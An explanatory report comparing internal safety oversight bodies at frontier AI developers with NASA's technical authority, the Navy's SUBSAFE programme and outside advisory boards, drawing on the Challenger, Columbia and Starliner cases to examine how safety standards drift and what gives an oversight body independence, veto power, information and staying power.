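# Safety oversight bodies inside AI companies, compared with NASA's technical authority and other precedents

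## How safety standards slip, and what an oversight body is supposed to do about it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for (help with making biological weapons, for instance) and what they will do when they find one. The company that writes the framework also wants to release the model, so several developers have set up oversight bodies. These are committees, officers, boards or reporting channels meant to check the safety decisions of the people who run a project. NASA, the US Navy, the nuclear power industry and Boeing built similar bodies decades earlier, so they offer a much longer record of what works.

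Organisations usually become unsafe through drift, in which their practice gradually moves away from their own safety standards in steps that each look acceptable, and seldom through an open decision. One case that investigators have documented in unusual detail involves the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters. The seals failed on 28 January 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger 73 seconds after launch and killing its crew of seven.

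### The O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters from stacked steel segments, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint to keep the burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded the rings. In June 1977 NASA required most flight systems to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely if one part failed. The second ring was there to meet that requirement. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that nobody at Thiokol or NASA had expected hot gas to touch either ring.

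Engineers knew of problems with the joint before it first flew. In a 1977 pressure test, its metal parts bent away from each other and pressed less tightly on the rings, although Thiokol had predicted that the parts would close. Marshall engineers objected in memos from 1977 to 1979. Thiokol doubted that the effect mattered, and NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims. In November 1980 NASA classed the joint as "Criticality 1R", the R standing for redundant, although the engineers who wrote the entry admitted in it that they did not know whether the second ring would seal once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

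The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, burned 0.053 inches out of a primary O-ring in one of the boosters. Nobody raised this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and stopped classifying the joint as redundant. NASA's rules, as described by the Presidential Commission, required a waiver for any part whose failure alone could kill the crew. A waiver is formal permission to proceed although a requirement is not met. Headquarters granted it on 28 March 1983, days before the sixth flight. Michael Weeks, who signed it, later testified that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

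Damage to the booster joints then became routine. According to the Presidential Commission's table, engineers found erosion, escaped soot or heat marks after two of the first nine flights (one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect it) and twelve of the next fifteen, for a total of 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last. A safety test contributed to the damage. Technicians tested the rings by forcing air into the assembled joint, and NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch to make the test more reliable. The higher pressure also made holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints went from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Thiokol and NASA both knew that the higher test pressure was linked to the damage.

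Their answer to the damage was to work out how much of it they could live with. Thiokol calculated in early 1984 that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. On that margin of about five per cent NASA went on flying. By September 1984 the term in the readiness reviews was ["allowable" erosion](#), 

as the Presidential Commission recorded. A flight in April 1985 broke the calculation: a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas ate into the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a "launch constraint", a flag meant to hold until engineers have fixed a problem or shown that it will not recur. He waived it himself for six flights in a row.

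On the evening of 27 January 1986, with overnight temperatures forecast to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger with the O-rings in its booster joints below 53°F, the coldest they had flown. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap. The managers had compared only the flights with joint damage, which had taken place on both warm and cold days. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was much more common in the cold. It occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

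George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the advice, though he also said he would not launch against it. Thiokol's people left the call for half an hour. During the break, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission, a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch. Lund testified that the burden of proof had switched that night, and that his side had to show the motor would fail but could not. The two officials at the top of the launch chain did not hear about the argument, and they had not known about the launch constraint or its six waivers.

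### Why nobody needed to break a rule

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk because they kept getting away with it, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the practice to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same view. She wanted a case of organisational misconduct for a book, and chose three of the most controversial apparent rule violations to study. More than a year into the work, she found that all three had followed NASA's procedures (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). A waiver was a document signed after an extra review. "Acceptable risk" was standard wording in the charts for parts all over the shuttle, and NASA had a written procedure for deciding which risks qualified.

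She called what happened the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a known departure from a standard as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. She found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers found damage, took it as a warning, analysed it, and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Its safe return then became a precedent for accepting the next damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written many of the earlier assessments.

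Vaughan gives two reasons why it went on so long. The first is that managers and engineers worked in a place where trading safety against cost and schedule was normal. The second is that detail was lost as information moved up the chain, so that thick packages of charts and a day of argument at the lowest review became two pages and ten minutes at the highest. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing that flagged cold as a danger was cut to a one-page chart with no mention of temperature.

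Vaughan is probably too generous to NASA about 1985. The agency's own rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the Presidential Commission found no mention of this constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, also objected to her account, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." But her main point still holds. Before that reporting failure, NASA had been flying with eroded seals for over three years while largely following its rules. An oversight body that looks only for broken rules would have found little to object to for most of that time. Vaughan later saw the same "gradual slide into disaster" in the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

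### The same pressure on an AI release

A safety framework can weaken as the fail-safe requirement did. Suppose a developer has promised to complete a set of tests before each release. A new model is ready, a rival has just announced its own, and one test is unfinished. The previous model passed that test comfortably and the new one seems similar, so a manager approves the release. No harm results, and the shortened test becomes the precedent for the next model without anyone having lied or hidden anything.

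Competition biases each of those judgements against delay. A month's delay loses the company customers, revenue and perhaps staff, and everyone there can see the loss. In return, the delay somewhat lowers the chance of an accident that may never happen. NASA's booster managers faced a milder version of this pressure. One of them told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas damaged O-rings had no serious economic consequences. This pressure is a reason to expect standards to slip at AI companies, but it doesn't prove that they have slipped at any particular company.

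### Where an oversight body can sit

Banks and many other listed companies divide responsibility for risk using a scheme called the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed that AI companies adopt it. At the time, judging by public information, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories had done so. The proposal is useful here because it separates four places from which someone can check a project.

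The researchers and product managers who build the model are the first line. Schuett makes them responsible for managing its risks because they are closest to those risks, but they also have the most to gain from a release. Mulloy was in the same position. He ran the booster project, and he both imposed and lifted the constraint on it.

Schuett puts two functions inside the company but outside the project. Risk managers and lawyers (the second line) help the project and challenge it, but they answer to management. Internal auditors (the third line) check everyone else's work and report directly to the board. Schuett cites critics of the scheme who point out that risk managers can grow too close to the people they check, and may not realise that they see only what the project team chooses to show them.

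The company's board is above all three lines and can replace the chief executive or block a decision. But its outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, so Schuett wants auditors who report to them independently.

Auditors and testers from outside the company are the most detached from its interests. But they may lack context, companies may keep sensitive research from them, and an audit covers only one point in time.

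Nobody really knows how well the scheme works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but a perceived fall in risk is weak evidence of a real one. We therefore can't infer much from a body's place in the scheme about whether it can do its job.

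### Four questions to ask of any oversight body

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) wrote that NASA's safety system before Challenger was short of "resources, personnel, independence, and authority". Those shortages, and the fact that safety offices tend to disappear, suggest four questions.

| Question | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Who appoints, pays and can remove the body | Could the people it checks cut its budget or replace its members? |
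| Veto | Whether its no is final, and who can overrule it | If it refuses and the project wants to go ahead, does the project stop? |
| Sight | What information and staff it has | Could it discover a problem that the project had not reported? |
| Staying power | What it takes to weaken or abolish it | Who outside management would have to agree before the company closed it? |

NASA's safety oversight did badly on funding, veto power, access to information and staying power. Its safety offices drew their funding from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After Columbia, the investigators wanted an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, according to Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*. In 2002, a task force had suggested that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to every launch, so that it could stop any of them, which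 suggests that no such office had a veto even sixteen years after Challenger. Outside safety reviewers rarely learned of a problem unless NASA's engineers had already judged it serious. NASA had also created a reliability and quality office in the early 1960s with money from the human spaceflight programme, but it had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963.

An oversight body needs both information about a danger and the authority to act on it. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had the authority to stop it, but they did not know all the facts, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had. Thiokol's engineers recognized the danger but had no authority to stop the launch.

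### How far the comparison with NASA holds

Unlike AI companies, NASA is a public agency without commercial rivals, which is one objection to the comparison. Vaughan notes that NASA did compete for prestige in space and for federal money, and that after deep budget cuts it sped up the launch schedule to keep its funding. But no competitor could take its customers within weeks of a delay. Its managers also couldn't argue, as Anthropic has, that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. NASA's public status also made it easier to investigate. Vaughan could draw on more than 122,000 pages of its documents because a presidential commission had the power to demand them. For both reasons, an AI company's oversight body probably has a harder job than NASA's.

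Timing is a more serious difference. A shuttle endangers few people before launch, but a developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public can, and in that time it could do damage or thieves could copy it. A committee that meets only to approve releases would act too late to address those risks. However, a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, while nobody can recall a rocket after launch. The O-rings are still a parallel because NASA made its important choices about the seals over nine years of tests, waivers and reviews, much as a developer makes its own over successive models.

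The strongest objection to this comparison is that AI safety has few agreed standards. Rocket engineers had a written fail-safe requirement and could measure a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch. Each AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so an outsider may struggle to tell whether a standard slipped or the company revised it for good reasons. The difference is smaller than it looks, because NASA set its erosion limits only after erosion had appeared, and neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. But NASA had a requirement from 1977 against which investigators could measure everything that came later. For AI companies the nearest equivalent is the earlier text of their own frameworks, so it matters who can change that text and whether they must give reasons.

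Selection is also a problem. People study Challenger because it ended in disaster, and warnings look clearer to anyone who knows the ending. Vaughan makes this criticism of the commission, which called the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch and none of those who had favoured it. A handful of famous failures can be used to list specific weaknesses to look for, such as a budget that the project controls or a constraint that one manager can lift, but not to estimate the probability that a committee at OpenAI or Anthropic will fail. Where an AI company has one of these weaknesses, it should have to explain why the weakness will not matter this time.

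## NASA's technical authority: how it was designed, diluted and tested

The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and by 2003 managers saw the damage as something to repair between flights. The investigators asked NASA to create a technical authority, in which engineers outside a programme's chain of command own the technical standards and decide on exceptions to them. NASA has run some version of it since 2004, and two hard cases have tested it.

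### What the Columbia investigators asked for

NASA opened a new headquarters safety office a few months after Challenger, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. But the head of that office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency. Programmes in effect bought their safety checks from NASA's field centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it got. The shuttle programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety matters, and ran a pre-launch review in which he had to assess his own work.

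Recommendation R7.5-1, in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations*, was for an "independent Technical Engineering Authority" with at least eight powers:

- write and maintain the technical standards for every shuttle project
- grant waivers to those standards, as the only body able to do so
- study trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for analysing how parts can fail and for reporting hazards
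- analyse hazards that arise when parts of the vehicle interact
- decide what is and is not an anomaly
- verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch
- approve the plan for recertifying the ageing shuttles

The waiver power would have taken decisions like Lawrence Mulloy's on the booster seals away from the project. The power to define anomalies applies earlier and may be more important, because once a programme has classed a foam strike as routine maintenance, it no longer needs a waiver and nobody outside the programme has a reason to examine the strike.

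The investigators wanted the technical authority to have no responsibility for schedule or cost and to get its funding directly from headquarters. They did not expect better managers to solve the problem, because any programme manager has to care about money and dates. They therefore wanted somebody else to own the safety requirements. They had considered grounding the shuttle or asking only for better procedures before they settled on a change of structure.

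R7.5-1 contains no rule for what happens if NASA's administrator, who is above both the technical authority and the programme, sides with the programme.

### The Navy's submarine programme

The investigators took much of the design from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping water out of submarines and getting a flooding submarine back to the surface. The Navy started it two months after the USS Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst. During Thresher's last refit, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent of them below standard, but the boat went back to sea with the rest untested.

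SUBSAFE requires the builder to hold "objective quality evidence" for every part that keeps the sea out or helps the submarine surface. This means measurements, test results and material records that somebody else can check. Without this evidence, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however confident the engineers are. A yard that later opens a certified system for repair must document the new work to the same standard. In the programme's early years, the Navy limited the depth and manoeuvres of each existing submarine until it was certified.

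Three parties share power. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule and chooses among designs the technical authority has found acceptable. The technical authority owns the requirements, and a separate safety and quality office checks that everyone has complied with them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a programme manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the agreement of both the technical authority and the safety and quality office.

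Auditors then check the evidence for each submarine after construction or a major overhaul, before it can operate without restrictions. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including shipyards and the Navy's own offices.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, a Navy engineer, told a congressional committee in October 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it had lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE.

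That comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect. Many of the 16 were primitive boats from the first decades of submarine service. The Navy lost only three submarines between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. One sank after a battery fire and another after a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE covers. The third, Thresher, was the only modern loss of the kind that the programme exists to prevent. Even so, no certified submarine has sunk at sea in more than sixty years, and the Navy's insistence on evidence directly addresses the fault that Thresher's yard had left unresolved.

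The shuttle was much harder to certify than a submarine. SUBSAFE has a narrow purpose, and the Navy grants few exceptions to its requirements. The Columbia investigators counted 4,222 shuttle items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of them. Separating the powers would change only who had to sign for those items, not how safe they were.

The investigators also praised two other organisations. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years and so is hard to remove over an unpopular decision. The investigators credited the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies launches for the US Air Force, with helping to bring the failure rate down to 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, though the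 two groups of launches may have differed in other ways.

### From warrant holders to three authorities

NASA's first version followed the recommendation fairly closely. Late in 2004 Sean O'Keefe, then the administrator, made the chief engineer the agency's independent technical authority. The chief engineer gave written warrants to senior engineers, each responsible for a system, such as the shuttle, or a discipline, such as structures. Warrant holders worked outside the programmes, decided on changes and exceptions to the technical requirements in their field, and were personally accountable for those decisions.

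In 2005 Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed the risks of this scheme for NASA, partly by simulating it. The authority sustained itself in most runs, but in a minority it did well at first and then lost influence, and risk climbed again. A new administrator replaced the real authority within about a year, so NASA never found out which course it would have taken.

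Michael Griffin, an aerospace engineer, became NASA administrator in April 2005. He wanted the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, where most of the engineers worked, to hold technical authority. From 2006 NASA divided technical authority into three types: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The name no longer included the word "independent". The administrator delegates the three types to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief health and medical officer respectively. Engineering and safety authority then passes mainly through the centre directors to individuals assigned to each programme.

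There is a good argument for Griffin's version. A centre's engineers know the hardware and hear about problems early, whereas a small group of warrant holders further from the work would depend on others for their facts. Splitting the authority also gives safety staff and doctors their own route to senior management. The drawback is that the checkers now belong to centres that need the programmes' work. A centre director who wins a large share of a programme keeps laboratories open and engineers employed.

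NASA's rules partly deal with this by barring programmes from paying the people who hold technical authority over them. But those people rely on many other engineers, whose hours the programmes often pay for. In May 2026, Isaacman told staff in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* that NASA would change how it distributes money so that centres could keep their critical capabilities regardless of their near-term missions. The Columbia investigators wanted a similar arrangement 23 years earlier, but for the technical authority itself.

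### How a dissent travels today

NASA's rules for spaceflight projects define a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that an individual thinks important enough for higher management to review and decide. Anyone on a project can raise one. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can also state the disagreement and then support the decision, in which case it goes no further. A formal dissent goes through these steps:

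1. The two sides write a joint document, setting out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons, and what each side recommends. If time is short they can present the case orally and write it up later.
2. They send it to the next level of management, and notify the level above that.
3. The manager at that level decides and puts the decision in writing. The dissenter gets a copy, and another goes into the project's records.
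4. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal to the next level, and so on up to the administrator.

The joint document is a sensible response to the Challenger accident, in which the officials who gave final approval for the launch never learned of the argument the night before. It requires both sides to agree on the facts and makes it harder for a manager to soften someone else's objection when passing it on.

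When some danger remains after engineers have done what they can, the programme also needs the technical authorities' formal agreement that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it, or someone who speaks for them, must consent as well. The programme manager then formally accepts the risk.

If a technical authority refuses, the dispute goes up both chains of command until someone settles it. Under the rules, this should happen before the programme acts whenever possible, but a programme manager can "proceed at risk" in the meantime, after telling the next level up, if that seems best for the programme. On a design decision this may do little harm, because engineers can still change the design. But by the time the dispute is settled, the programme may have spent so much on its choice that reversing it looks unreasonable.

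Both chains end with the administrator. In July 2025, current and former NASA employees who objected to cuts and reorganisation addressed *The Voyager Declaration* to Sean Duffy, the interim administrator, as "the final step in the chain of Technical Authority".

### STS-121: two refusals and a launch

Griffin had to use that final power within months of setting up the new arrangement. STS-121, planned for July 2006, was the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound had come off a long ramp on the fuel tank but missed the shuttle. NASA removed the long ramps but left dozens of smaller ones, which stopped ice from forming on metal brackets and could also shed foam.

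At the flight readiness review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go". NASA had given the smaller ramps its worst risk rating, probable in likelihood and catastrophic in effect. Both men wanted engineers to redesign the ramps before the shuttle flew again.

Griffin decided to launch. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, cameras and inspections in orbit would show it, and the crew could shelter at the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He therefore thought he was risking the vehicle rather than the crew, and he accepted that losing it would probably end the shuttle programme. He also doubted that "probable" was the right word for a failure that had not occurred in more than a hundred flights. Shuttle managers also wanted to test one change at a time, and removing the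 large ramps had already changed the airflow around the tank.

His other reason was the schedule. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010 and the space station was unfinished, so a delay in 2006 would squeeze the remaining flights together and put more pressure on later crews and managers. Hurried launches are dangerous, so this was a real safety argument. But the Columbia investigators had wanted to keep arguments of this kind away from whoever judged technical risk, and he was deciding at the one level where their design could not do that.

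Scolese and O'Connor did not take the matter further. In a joint statement, they said they still wanted the redesign before launch but did not think the crew's safe return was in danger. They added that the agency was taking the risk knowingly. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely with no serious damage.

The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right. Even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been an alarmingly high one in twenty, the flight would still have succeeded nineteen times in twenty. Griffin's appeal to the ramps' flight record also uncomfortably resembles the reasoning about O-rings, and about foam before 2003. But the way NASA made the decision did improve. The head of the agency heard the objection from the people who held it, decided in public, and took personal responsibility for the result.

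### Starliner: dissent without a clear process

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule under a 2014 NASA contract to carry astronauts to the space station. NASA also hired SpaceX for the same job, so that it would still have a vehicle if one was grounded. Starliner first flew with a crew on 5 June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of them and the capsule docked. The astronauts had expected to stay for one or two weeks, but they came home nine months later in a SpaceX capsule.

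NASA knew about problems with the thrusters before it put people on board. Some had failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they might get hotter than engineers had qualified them for. An investigation team interviewed 66 people and produced a 312-page report, which NASA released in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the report as finding that NASA had accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, said that after the earlier flights, reviewers had often stopped before finding the direct cause, applied a fix, or accepted the fault as unexplained.

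This is the normalization of deviance that Diane Vaughan described in her account of NASA in the 1980s, but this time the technical authorities were in place. Under NASA's rules they had to agree that the remaining risk to the crew was acceptable, so either they agreed or someone above them settled the matter. Scolese and O'Connor had publicly refused, but no senior official did so this time. More likely, the authorities shared the programme's view of the thrusters, or at least lacked the data to challenge it. Their right to refuse was of little use if they had come to see the risk as the programme did.

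The disagreement after docking was over whether Wilmore and Williams should return in Starliner. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, described it at a public meeting (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, were signalling that the astronauts would come back in Starliner. "Other NASA entities in the decision process were not in concurrence," Precourt said. He did not name them in the remarks Clark quotes, so it is hard to know how much of the resistance came from the engineering and safety authorities.

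One person told the investigators that opposing the programme's position that summer felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend all of them in case the decision on the crew's return was made there. Some thought NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Robert Lund made the same complaint about the night before the Challenger launch.

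On 24 August 2024 NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It landed safely in September, but another thruster, this time in the crew module, failed on the way down. That left a single thruster to control one direction of movement, and the investigators wrote that losing it would have killed a crew. Dissent therefore reached NASA's leadership and affected the outcome, but it seems to have done so through weeks of argument and accumulating test data, without the orderly escalation that NASA's rules describe.

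#### Why NASA did not declare a mishap

Part of the confusion arose because NASA declared neither a mishap nor a "high-visibility close call" after Starliner briefly lost control near the space station in 2024 with two astronauts on board. NASA's procedures call for a mishap declaration after an injury, destruction of property or a failed mission, and senior leaders can declare a high-visibility close call for a serious near miss. Either declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation and brought in people from outside the teams involved. NASA had declared a close call after Starliner's first test flight in 2019, which carried no crew. The panel concluded that for a long time it was unclear who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide.

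Part of the explanation is that the rules left room for judgement. The capsule had docked, nobody was hurt, and the mission was continuing. But NASA's criteria for a Type A mishap, its most serious class, include an unexpected departure from controlled flight, as well as damage or mission costs of $2 million or more. Isaacman said that Starliner had exceeded the cost threshold by a factor of 100, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

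He also linked the missing declaration to concern for the programme's reputation, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). When NASA finally declared a Type A mishap on 19 February 2026, it admitted in a statement that its wish for two crew providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the mission and just after it.

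R7.5-1 would have given this decision to the technical authority it proposed, whose eight powers included deciding "what is and is not an anomaly". In 2024 the decision was up to senior leaders who also wanted Starliner to succeed. The advisory panel has since asked NASA to rewrite its procedures so that it must promptly declare any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

The panel was also slow to see this. It commended NASA's handling of the flight in its report on 2024, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*.

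### Four principles and a shrinking workforce

In its next annual report, published in February 2026, the panel set out what it thinks technical authority needs. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists four principles: assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources, and sustained commitment from leaders.

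The first of these comes almost directly from R7.5-1, and the other three reflect later events. Consistency became harder to maintain when NASA began buying flights from companies. The panel blamed fixed-price service contracts for blurring responsibilities and giving NASA too little technical oversight of vehicles still in development. It wants future contracts to give NASA as much access as its responsibility for the risk requires.

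The panel was more immediately worried about resources. "Throughout 2025, personnel departed NASA at a rate not seen in years," it wrote, as quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. It expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *NASA* (2026) that the workforce was cut by more than 20 per cent in 2025 and that this was affecting many projects. The panel did commend NASA for strengthening its risk management during a turbulent year.

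### How technical authority answers the four questions

The technical authority is independent of the projects it checks, but its independence from NASA's leadership is doubtful. Programme managers can neither dismiss nor pay the engineers who check their work. But the administrator chooses the chief engineer, and in May 2026 Isaacman gave that title to Amit Kshatriya, who was already associate administrator, the agency's highest civil service post. Isaacman argued that this fitted the Columbia investigators' conclusions because the directorates that run NASA's missions would now report directly to the administrator, leaving Kshatriya free to give objective technical advice.

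He has a point, since Kshatriya no longer has to defend the missions he judges. But the centre directors still report to Kshatriya, so he has to manage a large organisation as well as the engineering standards. The administrator, who hears the last appeal against a programme, now directly supervises the people who run the programmes. In the same letter, Isaacman asked for technical authorities "with a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience", which is odd because their job sometimes requires them to delay work. The chief engineer's deputy is also temporary, as the astronaut and engineer Christina Koch became acting deputy on 1 November (Dodson, 2026, *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer*).

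The veto can stop a programme manager but not the administrator. In 2006, Griffin overruled objections to launching STS-121, and he needed no approval from outside NASA. A refusal does force the administrator to take personal responsibility for overruling it, which probably discourages careless decisions, but it offers much less protection when the administrator is the one in a hurry.

How much the technical authorities know about a vehicle depends on who builds it. NASA engineers had long experience with the shuttle's hardware, and in 2006 they could argue in detail about individual foam ramps. On Starliner, the investigators named NASA's early "hands-off approach" as a root cause because it left the agency with too little data and knowledge about the capsule. Isaacman said NASA had lacked the understanding it needed to certify the vehicle with confidence.

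Durability is the weakest of the four. The version closest to R7.5-1 lasted less than two years. Technical authority rests on NASA's own directives, which an administrator can rewrite, as Griffin did. NASA's leaders raised the possibility of further changes at a staff meeting in June 2025, and *The Voyager Declaration* expressed concern that budget cuts were the motive. Isaacman's reorganisation required recommendations within 60 days on how to "better align, integrate, and empower" the authorities while preserving their independence. It also raised the idea of a fourth authority to represent the teams who operate spacecraft.

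The technical authorities could become weaker even if the directives don't change. A safety team that loses the engineers who can run its own calculations has to rely on the programme's calculations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's safety staff in that position in 2003. They could approve what the programme presented, or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information.

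## Outside boards: NASA's safety panel, the nuclear operators' institute and Axon's ethics board

An organisation can also ask outsiders, who have no project to defend, to check its safety decisions, though they usually can't stop a project. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which criticised the agency over Starliner, can only advise. The same is true of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear utilities inspect one another, and was true of the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Advice from these three bodies has had very different effects.

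### A safety panel created by Congress

On 27 January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. That August Congress created NASA's safety panel in the law authorising the agency's 1968 budget. The panel has at most nine members, who visit NASA's centres and contractors, hold public meetings about four times a year and publish an annual report.

NASA has a good deal of control over the panel. Under NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the administrator appoints the members to six-year terms, and up to four of them can be NASA employees. NASA pays the running costs, about $700,000 a year, and supplies up to two full-time staff. A NASA employee calls every meeting and approves the agenda. But the panel chooses its own chair and reports to Congress as well as to the administrator, so NASA cannot easily suppress a finding.

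The panel's record before the Columbia accident is mixed. In 1996, as NASA was handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, the panel concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that this passing grade "proved temporary". In 1999, after several close calls, a separate review team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk.

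In September 2001 the panel's chair, Richard Blomberg, told the Senate that NASA's planning and investment did not match the risks of flying an ageing vehicle until 2020 or beyond. In its next annual report, which Spaceflight Now covered in March 2002, the panel wrote that its safety concerns "have never been greater".

In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, Blomberg told a House subcommittee in April that NASA was spending most of the shuttle's budget on current flights and putting off upgrades and repairs. Its engineers had learned the vehicle's quirks over more than a hundred missions, but that knowledge would gradually become unreliable as parts outlasted their design lives and began to fail in new ways. Many of the people who had that knowledge were also retiring. A weld that nobody had inspected for many years had just burst in a fuel line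 on a launch platform built for the Apollo programme. Blomberg said managers could go from safe to unsafe operation without knowing it.

This describes drift well, but Blomberg did not mention foam. He said that safety had not yet been compromised and that he was not worried about the next flight "or perhaps the one after that". Columbia's last launch was the fourth after he spoke. NASA had planned safety upgrades, most of which it cancelled or deferred. They included better tyres, cockpit electronics and engine monitoring, but nothing to keep foam on the fuel tank, so NASA would probably have lost Columbia even if it had paid for them all.

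### How NASA lost two panels in two years

Two days after the accident, Broad and Hulse (2003) reported in *NASA Dismissed Advisers Who Warned About Safety* that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants the year before. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, had quit in protest. Seymour Himmel, one of those removed, said the panel had been "telling it like it was". NASA replied that it had changed the panel's charter in April 2001 to rotate the membership, that the people leaving had served an average of 12 years, and that it wanted new skills.

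NASA adopted the rule eleven months before the panel's harshest report, so the rule can't have been a punishment for that report. But the panel had been complaining about staffing for several years, so the rule could still have been a convenient way to remove critics.

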